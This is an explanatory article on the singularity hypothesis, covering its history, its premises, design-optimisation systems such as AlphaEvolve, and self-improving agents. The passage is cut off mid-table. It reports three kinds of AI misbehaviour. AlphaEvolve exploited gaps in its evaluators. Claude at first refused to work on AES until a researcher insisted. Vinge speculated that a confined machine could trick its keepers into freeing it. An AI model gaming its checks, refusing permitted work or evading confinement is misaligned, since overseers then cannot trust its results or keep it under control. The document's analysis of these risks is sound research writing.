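# The technological singularity: the hypothesis that machines will improve their own designs, and why it was contested

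## What the hypothesis claims

The singularity hypothesis is that machines will improve their own designs and grow in intelligence at an accelerating rate, leaving human intelligence far behind and fundamentally changing human history. This hypothetical turning point is called the technological singularity. Mathematicians proposed the idea in the mid-twentieth century, and science-fiction writers and futurists later popularized it. Philosophers and computer scientists have since treated it as an argument and examined its premises.

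People design computers and the programs that run on them. If they built a machine that was better at this work than they are, it could design a successor that was a better designer still, and so on, without any human engineer taking part. This process, in which a system's improvements to itself make it better at finding further improvements, is called recursive self-improvement. The expected outcome, in which machines design ever better machines until they far surpass human intelligence, has been called an intelligence explosion since the 1960s. Most of the dispute is about whether the process would keep accelerating or slow down after a few rounds.

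### Where the idea came from

The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it marks a point at which a quantity stops being finite. For instance, 1/x grows past any limit as x shrinks towards zero. Physicists borrowed the word for the centre of a black hole, where the equations give an infinite density.

John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, seems to have been the first to apply the term "singularity" to history, though the evidence is second-hand. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, a memorial article by a fellow mathematician and friend, recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology. It seemed to the two men to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam gave the subject only one sentence, in which he named no cause and didn't mention thinking machines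 or intelligence. In a letter to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) described the first draft of the article as "written in haste". His sentence is decent evidence that von Neumann thought technology was heading for some kind of break, but weak evidence that he had a theory of how it would come about.

The British statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he wrote that people could have a sufficiently good machine design a better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly follow. He gave talks on the subject in 1962 and 1963 and finished the written version in May 1964, according to his own note, which flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces. The paper appeared in the annual *Advances in Computers*, in a volume with a 1965 copyright that many bibliographies date to 1966.

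Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, spent most of the paper on how brains store meaning and recall it, because he thought engineers would need to understand this first. He expected the first such machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. The passage that made the paper famous takes only a few lines, and Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, a philosopher's long analysis of the idea, treats it as the basic argument. It has four steps:

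- An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human being, however clever.
- Designing machines is one of those activities.
- An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
- There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which makes the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make.

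The first two steps establish that a machine that surpasses people at everything also surpasses them at designing machines. The last step, an explosion, requires more than one better machine. The second machine must be able to design a third, and the third a fourth, without the gains shrinking so fast that the series stalls. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he offered no separate argument that these conditions would hold.

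Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, gave the singularity its modern name and a different emphasis. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) defined it as "a point where our models must be discarded". He expected it to follow the creation of minds greater than human ones, which could happen in four ways: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the brain. He argued that animals often adapt to problems no faster than natural selection works, while people can run through possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought that minds running such simulations at far higher speeds would surpass us roughly as we surpass animals. He first noticed the effect in science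 fiction, where writers who tried to extrapolate technology honestly kept reaching a future they could not describe.

Vinge also quoted Ulam's sentence, but noted that von Neumann appeared to be thinking of ordinary progress. Vinge considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity.

The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to its widest audience. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) described the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it irreversibly transforms human life. He based his argument on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that technology, like biological evolution before it, improves exponentially. He estimated that the rate of fundamental technical innovation doubles every decade. By that estimate, all the progress of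 the twentieth century would have taken about twenty years at the pace of the year 2000, and the progress of the twenty-first century would take about 20,000 years at that pace.

Kurzweil said explicitly that growth rates would stay finite throughout. In his account, the singularity is how a very steep stretch of the growth curve will look to people with unenhanced brains. He expected many people to merge with the technology and keep up.

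### Three meanings of one word

By the 2000s, writers were using "singularity" for several different claims. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, sorted them into three schools in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which researches the dangers of advanced AI. He separated each school's modest core claim from its stronger one.

| School | Advocates | Core claim | Strong claim |
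|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Kurzweil | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming | Change follows smooth curves, so forecasters can say with fair precision when new technologies will arrive |
| Event horizon | Vinge | Minds that surpass ours will produce a future different in kind from anything before | Predicting what such minds will do takes a mind at least as clever, so the future after them is absolutely unpredictable |
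| Intelligence explosion | Good, Yudkowsky | Intelligence is the source of technology, so technology that raises intelligence closes a loop | Each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process climbs to superintelligence before physical limits stop it |

The core claims support one another. Someone can believe that technology speeds up, that it will produce minds better than ours, and that those minds will produce better minds still. The strong claims conflict, as Yudkowsky showed with a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to the year 2099. If machines smarter than people arrive before then, the forecast contradicts the event-horizon view, because it predicts what those machines will achieve. It also contradicts the intelligence explosion, because fast machine designers would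 push progress well above a curve that human engineers produced. The event horizon and the intelligence explosion contradict each other too, since "superintelligence will follow quickly" is a prediction about the time after smarter-than-human minds exist.

The claims are easier to sort than the people who made them, because Vinge and Kurzweil each made more than one. Vinge said that Good had captured the essence of the runaway, and he expected each generation of minds to arrive sooner than the last. Kurzweil borrowed the image of the event horizon, the boundary around a black hole past which no one outside can see. But in the questions and answers that accompany *The Singularity Is Near*, he said that physicists reason successfully about black holes without entering one, and that we can reason about the singularity in the same way. He also described machines that have access to their own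 design and improve themselves in an ever faster cycle. This is Good's loop, which Kurzweil treated as the last part of a trend that began long before computers.

Different evidence bears on each claim. Long series of data on computing prices can support or undermine the claim of accelerating change, but they are very little help in judging whether a machine that redesigns itself would make its next redesign easier or harder. People still switch between the meanings. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, declared that we are now in the singularity, and described it as one exponential curve without a decisive tipping point. Taken at face value, this is a claim about accelerating change, and it could be true even if no machine ever redesigned itself without help.

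From here on, "singularity hypothesis" refers to the claim about self-improving machines, the one that descends from Good.

### A more exact statement

The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the hypothesis, gives one of its more careful formulations in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. Building on work by Amnon Eden and colleagues, he divides the hypothesis into three parts: a quantity, a claim that this quantity will grow at an accelerating rate, and a claim that the growth will produce a discontinuity in human history.

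The hypothesis holds that the general intelligence of artificial agents will grow through recursive self-improvement. This assumes that general intelligence is a single quantity that machines can have more or less of. Some critics reject that assumption, but Thorstad grants it for the sake of argument to concentrate on growth.

"Accelerating" growth can mean growth that speeds up in absolute terms or in relative terms. Going from 1 unit to 2 is the same absolute growth as going from 2 to 3, but the same relative growth as going from 2 to 4. Exponential growth accelerates only in the absolute sense. If a quantity doubles every two years, each doubling adds more units than the last, but the relative growth rate stays the same. Exponential growth can also be slow. At 2 per cent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, compared with twenty years if it doubled every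 two years.

For this reason many advocates have in mind hyperbolic growth, which is faster because the growth rate itself rises with size, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh compares 2<sup>t</sup>, which is finite at every moment, with 1/(1 − t), which has no finite value at t = 1. Only the second has a mathematical singularity. Thorstad takes an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), in which a machine's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. No real quantity becomes infinite, so a formula like this can only describe growth before it reaches some limit.

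Advocates also need a reason to expect growth to stay fast while intelligence increases by several orders of magnitude. As a caution, Thorstad gives the example of world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A well-known 1960 model fitted a hyperbola to the trend, which implied that population would become infinite by 2026. But growth had already been slowing for decades by then, and Thorstad cites a United Nations projection that population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

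Thorstad cites two proposals for how far machine intelligence must grow to count as a discontinuity. The AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel set the minimum at a hundred to a thousand times the human level. Chalmers describes a machine at least as far beyond the cleverest human as the cleverest human is beyond a mouse. Machines that only equalled people would not qualify, however much they changed the economy.

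This version comes from an opponent and is demanding, but there are weaker ones. Yudkowsky's strong claim does not require any particular growth curve. A thousandfold gain takes only about ten doublings, and a burst that stopped there would fully meet Loosemore and Goertzel's criterion. Proving that intelligence cannot grow hyperbolically forever therefore does not rule out rapid growth that lasts long enough to satisfy these weaker versions.

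### The five premises

Good's argument fits into a few lines because it takes several things for granted. The hypothesis, in the form most of its advocates have held, depends on five premises.

1. Improving a design is work that an algorithm can do.
2. The algorithm can do this work on itself.
3. Each gain makes the next gain at least as easy to find.
4. No step in the cycle has to wait for people or for slow physical processes.
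5. The process begins within some decades.

An algorithm is a procedure exact enough for a computer to carry out, so the opening premise is, in effect, that engineering can be automated. When Vinge imagined a world in which the singularity never came, he pictured hardware progress levelling off because nobody had managed to automate the increasingly complex work of designing hardware.

A machine can do design work without improving itself. A program that finds better shapes for aircraft wings, for example, leaves its own code unchanged. For the loop to close, the machine must improve itself, or at least the system that builds its replacement. The machine in Good's definition surpasses people at every intellectual activity, but the loop requires only that it surpass them at designing AI systems. A machine that excelled at this could start the loop even if it was mediocre at law or poetry.

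The explosion depends on the premise about the ease of further gains. If it is false, machines may still improve themselves, but each round brings smaller gains or takes longer. Chalmers defends a related premise, which he calls the proportionality thesis: a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Good assumed the premise without naming it or arguing for it.

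Even if a machine finds improvements easily, it might have to wait months for a training run or years for a new factory. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* therefore distinguishes three feedback loops by what the machines must improve: software alone, software and chip technology, or software, chip technology and chip production. Software has the shortest delays because a new version requires only training a new model, while chip production has the longest because it requires building new plants. On this view, the fourth premise could hold for software but fail for chip production, which would make the explosion narrower.

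The premise about timing is largely independent of the others. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built before 2000, Vinge said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, and Kurzweil set the date of the singularity at 2045. Even if all three are wrong, machines could still begin improving their own designs later.

People who reject the hypothesis often accept part of this list. Walsh expected AI to exceed human intelligence within a few decades and denied only that runaway improvement would follow. He thought people might have to do much of the hard work of programming the improvements themselves. Thorstad is also willing to grant that machines may approach human intelligence, but he objects to the claims about growth. For both, the decisive question is whether gains keep making further gains easy, and evidence that machines are becoming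 very capable does not settle it.

The premises that gains stay easy to find and that no step has to wait for people can also be partly true. Gains might become slightly harder to find while the number of machine researchers grows fast enough to compensate, and a step that waits for people might be delayed by a day or a decade. If either premise failed only partly, a slower version of the hypothesis could still be true. The hypothesis would be false if algorithms could not improve designs at all, or could never improve their own.

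### Why it counts as a catastrophic risk

Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention we need make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition people often omit when they quote him. In 1959 he had written more bluntly that the outcome might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. Alan Turing had already said in 1951 that we should at some stage expect the machines to take control, a passage that *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012) includes in a timeline of early arguments. Speed makes the danger worse, because people normally make a new technology safe by watching it fail and correcting it. In an early warning, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) compared our position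 to that of a driver whose car may hit the wall before he has reacted to what he sees. In an intelligence explosion, engineers might find a mistake in one machine's aims only after that machine had designed several successors, each more capable than the last and each possibly with the same mistake. Vinge doubted that confining a machine would give people enough time to correct it, because a mind that thought a million times faster than its keepers would have years, by its own clock, to devise helpful advice that would also set it free. He counted the physical extinction of humanity among the possible results. The danger requires both rapid growth and a machine that isn't docile, since a docile machine could help to repair its own faults, and slow growth would leave people time to repair them.

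## How an algorithm finds and removes flaws in a design

For decades, engineers have had algorithms that improve designs, so the first premise of the singularity hypothesis is the easiest to test. Most of these algorithms work by design optimisation, which means searching among variants of a design for one that scores better on a stated test. The part that assigns the score, called the evaluator, can be a stopwatch, a simulation, a proof checker or a human judge.

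In its simplest form the search is a short loop:

1. Write the design down in a form that a program can alter, such as a list of numbers or a piece of code.
2. Make a small change to produce a variant.
3. Run the evaluator on the variant to get a score.
4. Keep the variant if it scores better than the current design, and otherwise discard it.
5. Return to step 2.

Programmers call this hill climbing, because every change the program keeps raises the score. The program can remove flaws without first diagnosing them. A flaw here is any feature that holds the score down, and the program removes it by coming across a variant that lacks it.

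### A search that gets stuck

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) introduces the method with a puzzle about graphs. A graph is a set of points with lines, called edges, joining some of the pairs. The task is to draw as many edges as possible among 50 points without creating a triangle or a closed loop of four edges. Fifty points form 1,225 pairs, so there are 2<sup>1225</sup> possible graphs, far too many for any computer to check. With only five points, there are ten pairs, and a reader can follow that version by hand.

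The score is the number of edges, minus two for every triangle or four-edge loop. The program starts with no edges and proposes one change at a time.

| Proposed change | Edges | Forbidden loops | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Join 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Keep |
| Join 2 and 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | Keep |
| Join 1 and 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | Discard |
| Join 3 and 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 | Keep |
| Join 4 and 5 | 4 | 0 | 4 | Keep |
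| Join 5 and 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 | Keep |

The result is a pentagon, and no graph on five points scores higher. But if the program had proposed edges in another order, it could have joined point 1 to each of the other four, making a star with a score of 4. Ten single changes to the star are possible. Removing any of its four edges lowers the score to 3, and adding any of the six missing edges creates a triangle, which also lowers the score to 3. Because every change makes the design worse, the program stops there and never reaches the pentagon.

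The star is a local optimum, a design that beats all its close neighbours although a better one exists further away. To escape it, the program can start again from a different design, occasionally accept a worse score, or make bigger changes. For example, if it can replace one edge with another in a single step and accept a tie, two replacements turn the star into a chain of four edges, still with a score of 4, and one more edge closes the chain into a pentagon. None of these methods guarantees finding the best design in a large problem, and the people running the search usually can't tell whether it has stopped at the best design or at a lesser local optimum.

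### The evolved antenna

An evolutionary algorithm is a hill climber that works on a population of designs at once, creating new variants from the high-scoring designs and dropping the low-scoring ones. Linden, Hornby and colleagues used this method to design a radio antenna for Space Technology 5, a NASA mission of three small satellites that launched on 22 March 2006. The antenna was the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

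The team described each antenna as a small program of building instructions, such as "add a wire of this length" and "turn by this angle". A simulator calculated how the finished shape would send and receive. The score combined several penalties, including one for a weak signal at the angles that mattered and one for a poor electrical match at the two radio frequencies. After many generations, the algorithm produced an odd, organic-looking bent wire. Meanwhile, a contractor had designed an antenna by conventional methods. On a mock-up of the satellite, a pair of the contractor's antennas reached 38 per cent efficiency, and a pair of evolved ones reached 93 per cent. The evolved design took about three person-months of work, compared with five for the conventional one.

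NASA then changed the orbit while the first evolved antenna was in qualification tests. The satellites would fly much lower and need a signal in directions that the original requirements had left out. The engineers saw that the symmetry of their four-armed antenna caused a blind spot directly overhead. They limited the algorithm's search to single-armed shapes, excluded branching wires because the branches had been hard to build precisely, and rewrote the score. Within a month they had a new prototype.

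The algorithm searched for the design, but the engineers chose the kind of antenna, ruled out shapes the workshop couldn't make and decided how much weight to give each angle. They also had a simulator fast enough to test huge numbers of shapes and accurate enough that the designs it rated highest worked when built. Linden and colleagues expected the method to succeed in other areas of aerospace that had equally good simulators.

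### AlphaEvolve

The antenna program made its changes blindly, whereas AlphaEvolve, a system from Google's AI laboratory, uses a language model to propose them. The design being changed is a computer program. The model receives some of the best programs found so far, along with advice from the user, and writes altered versions. The evaluator runs and scores each version, and the high-scoring ones go into the next round.

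A change of this sort takes far more computation than adding an edge to a graph, so the model's guesses have to be better to compensate. Georgiev and colleagues suggest why searching among programs can also help with local optima. The best graph on 50 points is highly symmetrical and can be generated by a short program. The many messy graphs on which a hill climber gets stuck mostly have no short description, so a search among short programs tends to avoid them.

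For most of the problems, AlphaEvolve wrote programs that carry out a search. Each program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, and receives the score of the object it finds. One slow call to the language model can then set off millions of quick trials. The highest-scoring programs tend to search widely in the early rounds and make fine adjustments in the later ones.

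Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the paper that announced the system, reported results in mathematics and in Google's own operations. The best-known result is a method for multiplying matrices, the grids of numbers whose multiplication takes up much of the work in training AI. Multiplying two four-by-four matrices takes 64 multiplications by the schoolbook method and 49 by a method Volker Strassen published in 1969. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that across 54 matrix sizes, the system matched the best known method in 38 cases and beat it in 14. The savings are mostly small, such as 32 multiplications instead of 33, but they compound because programs multiply large matrices by splitting them into small blocks. With 48 multiplications per block, the work grows roughly as the 2.79th power of the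 matrix's width, compared with the 2.81st for Strassen's method.

A scheduling rule written by AlphaEvolve recovers on average 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing capacity, which would otherwise go unused. AlphaEvolve also sped up a heavily used routine in the training of Gemini, Google's language model, by 23 per cent. That cut total training time by 1 per cent, which implies that the routine had taken up only about a twentieth of it. Gemini proposes AlphaEvolve's changes, so AlphaEvolve had slightly sped up the training of a model it relies on.

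A year later Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) listed uses well outside mathematics. In two days, the system found better rules for deciding which data a computer should keep in fast memory, work that had previously taken people months. It also made one of Google's databases write 20 per cent less to storage for the same amount of user data. It helped raise the success rate of a model that looks for workable settings for an electricity grid from 14 per cent to over 88 per cent. Designers of Google's AI chips now use it routinely.

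Georgiev and colleagues tried the system on 67 mathematical problems and published its failures along with its successes. It did best when a slightly better design got a slightly better score. In one problem about cylinders that must all touch one another, counting the touching pairs gave the search too little guidance, and a score based on the distances between the cylinders worked better. The system was good at finding combinations of standard ideas that nobody had taken the time to try, but the four mathematicians thought it was probably the wrong tool for problems that needed a new and deep insight.

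### A new algorithm for two old problems

A language model can also work more like a mathematician, reasoning its way to an algorithm and proving that it works. The proof then replaces the evaluator. In 2026 this approach settled two questions that experts had been unable to answer for decades.

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The standard method takes about n<sup>2</sup> steps. The all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) problem is to find the length of the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, and the classical methods take about n<sup>3</sup> steps. Researchers had trimmed these times slightly but had never lowered the exponents, and many came to assume that nobody could. They used these two assumptions, called the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses, to argue that dozens of other problems were hard too. *Truly Subquadratic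 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both hypotheses by lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP.

Earlier researchers had shown how to turn both problems into multiplying two long, thin matrices when only a small share of the entries in the product matter. The older methods wasted work because fast multiplication computes all the entries. The new algorithm takes a recursive method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982 and skips every branch of the calculation that contributes only to unwanted entries. The hard part was proving that this skips enough of the work. The two authors had tried similar ideas before, starting from other formulas, without success.

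An Anthropic employee asked an internal research version of Claude, the company's AI model, to check and improve some cryptographic constructions. The model instead developed this algorithm, in a session that produced 16 million tokens (fragments of text, mostly shorter than a word) without human input. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified, strengthened and extended the algorithm. After they finished the paper, an Anthropic model proved its main results again in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

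Ignoring fixed costs, the new method for 3SUM is faster by a factor of only n<sup>0.0008</sup>. This saves less than 2 per cent of the steps for a list of a billion numbers. To save half the steps, the list would need about 10<sup>376</sup> entries, vastly more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The fixed costs are enormous, so the algorithm probably has no practical use in its present form. Better exponents will come, and the paper leaves out some slightly better ones because their algorithms were much more complicated.

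Experts rightly treat the result as a landmark because it overturned an assumption on which a whole field had built, but it does not yet make machines run faster. The same caution applies to other AI discoveries offered as evidence for an intelligence explosion, since a self-improvement loop depends on how large each improvement is, not on how long people had failed to find it.

### HAWK: a flaw found but not removed

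Hill climbing removes flaws that nobody has identified. HAWK is an example of the reverse. It is a method for signing digital messages so that the recipient can be sure who sent them. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) explains that HAWK's designers, including researchers at Leiden and at the Dutch research institute CWI, meant it to withstand future quantum computers. It was a candidate in a competition that the US standards agency NIST runs to choose new signature methods, and it had passed two rounds of expert review over two years.

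Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how its model Claude Mythos Preview found a weakness that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The researcher who supervised it knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on things like keeping track of ideas. Nobody was using HAWK yet, so the discovery didn't endanger anyone's messages.

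Doubling the key length would restore the lost strength, but Anthropic noted that it would also remove many of the reasons for preferring HAWK to its rivals.

Finding a flaw is a different task from removing it. One working attack is enough to show that a scheme is weak. To repair the scheme, a designer has to make it strong again while keeping the compactness and speed that made it useful, and reviewers then have to check the new version for weaknesses. Some designs can't be fixed by a small change, just as no small change improves the star on five points, and the designers have to start from a different design. A machine that is very good at finding faults in its own design might therefore still improve slowly.

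Checking a finding can also take longer than making it. In the same project, Claude took a week to improve the best known attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Two researchers at Anthropic, who were not cryptographers, then took nearly a month to convince themselves that the result was correct. The HAWK finding was much easier to check, because they could run the whole attack and see it succeed.

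### Errors in the evaluator

A search removes only the flaws that its evaluator detects. Suppose the programmer of the five-point puzzle had penalised triangles but forgotten to penalise four-edge loops. The search could then arrive at a graph in which two points are each joined to the other three. This graph has six edges and no triangles, so it scores 6 and beats the pentagon. It also has three four-edge loops, so its correct score would have been 0.

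More searching makes this worse. If one variant in a hundred scores higher because of a fault in the evaluator, a person who tries five variants will probably not find one that does. A program that tries a thousand has only about a 4 in 100,000 chance of finding none, and it will keep any it finds because it selects by score alone. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve do this repeatedly and called it a "cheating phenomenon". Some of their evaluators, for example, had to confirm that a condition held everywhere but tested it only at selected points, and the system found solutions that exploited the gaps.

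One defence is a separate, stricter check outside the loop. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes a project in which each trial ran for about five hours on one processor and rounding errors could have made the score look better than it was. The team recalculated the winning solution in exact fractions, so that no rounding error could affect the published figure. NASA likewise checked its antenna by measuring it in a test chamber. Such checks work well when someone can say exactly what the design is supposed to do.

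Software often has no such specification. Programmers write tests, which run the program on a selection of cases, but a change that passes them may still be bad. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated how often this happens. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects, with automated tests to check whether an AI has solved each one. Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three of the projects. Most of the changes had passed the tests, and the maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written them.

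Maintainers review inconsistently, so METR also gave them 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68 per cent of these, and METR adjusted the AI results to account for this inconsistency. After the adjustment, maintainers would still not have merged about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The AI systems' success rates were on average 24 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than by the tests. Some of the rejected changes were merely untidy or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke code elsewhere or failed to fix the problem.

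The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. The systems also had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a change after a reviewer's comments, and METR thought better instructions would remove many of the faults. The figure of one half is therefore a poor guide to what AI can write today. It is better evidence about the tests, which passed many changes that the people who run the projects did not want. Training or searching against the same tests would not reward a stronger model for removing faults they cannot detect.

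Evaluators also reject good designs. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that a project's tests often check for one particular fix and so reject others that are just as good. This was rare in METR's sample, where the maintainers found it in one of the 27 problems they checked for it. OpenAI adds that such flaws have recently become easier to detect. An evaluator is itself a design that an algorithm can help improve, but the algorithm needs a further standard for judging evaluators. For software, that standard is so far the maintainers' opinion, whereas mathematical proofs can be judged by a small set of logical rules that a computer can apply.

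### Which designs an algorithm can improve

The premise is true where a computer can score a design quickly and correctly, and it was true well before the current AI systems. Such designs include routines that can be timed, circuits that software can verify, shapes that a good simulator can test, and algorithms that come with a checkable proof. The search can now go further from the starting design than it used to. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, a survey of the field, Yampolskiy (2015) thought that optimising against a well-understood score would bring quick early gains and then ever smaller ones, and would be unlikely to turn an algorithm into a fundamentally more capable one. That was a fair description of evolutionary algorithms at the time, but the 3SUM result shows that a machine can now find a new kind of algorithm where experts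 had stopped expecting one.

People still do much of the work around the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, lists what they must supply, including a problem statement and a starting program. The experts in the study spent many months discovering constraints they had not known they needed to state. Without those constraints, the system returned invalid solutions. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed only a few hours to set up a problem, but got much better results when the user was an expert on it.

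People contributed, among other things, the belief that an improvement existed. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve kept producing mathematical constructions larger than the best known. When Georgiev and colleagues told it that a smaller size was possible, without explaining how to reach it, its results improved at once and eventually matched the record. Claude at first refused to work on AES, on the grounds that nobody could improve on such a well-studied cipher, and after that the researcher contributed mainly by insisting that it keep trying. But nobody encouraged the model that found the 3SUM algorithm, or even asked it for one, so this kind of help may not be needed for much longer.

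The premise is weakest for designs whose quality shows only in use. No test can establish that a cipher has no undiscovered weakness, and it may take years to find out whether software is easy to maintain. An AI system's training speed is as easy to measure as the speed of any other program, and AlphaEvolve has already improved it. The system's general ability is much harder to score, and developers judge it partly by benchmarks like the one METR examined.

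## From improving a design to improving the designer

AlphaEvolve cut the training time of the model it relies on by 1 per cent. This improved the designer as well as a design, but it was a single small gain, and an intelligence explosion needs the improvements to continue. The singularity hypothesis therefore assumes that an algorithm can repeatedly redesign itself. Programs have changed their own code for decades, but mostly in ways that could never start an intelligence explosion.

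### Getting better at getting better

Yampolskiy sorts programs that change themselves by what the changes achieve. Self-modification alters the code without improving it, as when some computer viruses rewrite themselves so that security software won't recognise them. Self-improvement makes a program perform better, usually by tuning it, but keeps its basic method. Recursive self-improvement also requires that the program "gets better at getting better". Each version must be better than the original at producing later versions, and the program may replace its whole method more than once. In 2015 Yampolskiy knew of no working program that did this.

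A program that can improve itself may soon stop getting better. A supercompiler rewrites programs to make them run faster, and it can be applied to its own code. In Yampolskiy's illustration, the first pass makes it perhaps 20 per cent faster and the second 3 per cent, and after a few more passes the gain falls to zero. The supercompiler now runs faster, but it has gained no new methods for speeding up programs, and it has already used all its existing ones on itself.

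Extra hardware fails the test for a similar reason. A system that buys more memory will usually perform better, but it is no more skilled at finding improvements. Yampolskiy says the system would have to invent a faster kind of memory for the improvement to count as recursive.

Researchers call the program that would start the process a seed AI. Nobody knows how capable it would have to be. Yampolskiy guessed that it would need roughly human-level intelligence, though he didn't rule out less. He also thought human level might not be enough, because people have access to their own source code, in the form of DNA, and still don't understand how it produces their intelligence.

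### A machine that waits for a proof

Around 1980, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote EURISKO, an early attempt at a self-improving program. It applied heuristics, or rules of thumb about what is worth trying, and could also revise them. It found some useful new ones and then stalled. In the theoretical paper *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) described Lenat's self-modifying learner as "human-assisted" and "non-autonomous", and proposed a design that would need no human help.

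A Gödel machine changes its code only after proving that the change is worth making. It works like this:

1. The designer writes down a set of axioms. They describe the hardware, the machine's own program, whatever is known about its surroundings, and a utility function, which is a formula for the success the machine can expect over the rest of its life.
2. The machine works on its task with an ordinary problem-solving program. Meanwhile, it searches for a rewrite of its own code together with a proof about that rewrite.
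3. The proof must show that making the rewrite now gives higher expected utility than leaving the code as it is.
4. Once the machine finds such a proof, it makes the rewrite, which can replace any part of the code, including the part that searches for proofs.

This avoids the trap that stopped the hill climber at the star. The machine accepts a change only if it proves that the change beats waiting, since leaving the code as it is includes continuing the search and perhaps finding a better rewrite later. The proof also accounts for how the change will affect all later changes. The machine can even replace its utility function, but only after proving that the new one is better by the old one's standard.

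The proofs are hard to find. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it can't prove, so some useful rewrites will always be out of reach. Schmidhuber isn't troubled by this, because people face the same limit. Search time is a more practical problem. The machine starts by trying short programs that generate proofs, giving each one a share of the running time that shrinks rapidly with the program's length. If there are ten possible instructions, a program of twenty instructions gets one part in 10<sup>20</sup> of the running time. Even if that program needed only a millionth of a second to produce the proof, the search could take about three million years. The machine can replace its searcher with a faster one, but it has to find the proof for that change with the slow one, unless its designer supplies some useful theorems at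 the start.

Many changes also have effects that nobody can derive from axioms. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that writes code and receives an extra tool for running tests. A tool designed for a different setup may confuse the system, however useful it looks, so the only way to find out whether it helps is to try it.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

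Zhang and colleagues' system replaces the proof with a test. It works on coding agents, programs that use a language model to read, write and run code. An agent consists of the model, which stays fixed, and ordinary code that gives the model its tools and instructions. To improve itself, the agent can edit only this ordinary code. The agent is tested on editing code, so a better coding agent should also be better at improving itself.

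A run begins with one simple agent that has a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing and overwriting files. It then goes through 80 rounds, each of which produces a new agent:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents that score well and have few working offspring. An agent that solves half its tasks and has nine offspring gets about the same weight as one that solves a fifth and has none.
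2. A separate language model reads the record of a task on which the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes that improvement to a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent on 10 coding tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it can still edit code, even when it scores worse than its parent.

Keeping the weaker agents can help the search escape local optima. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents.

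Zhang and colleagues ran the system on SWE-bench Verified and on Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages. They also ran versions with one feature removed to measure how much each feature contributed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39% | 28% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30% |
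| Latest agent is always the parent | 23% | 14% |

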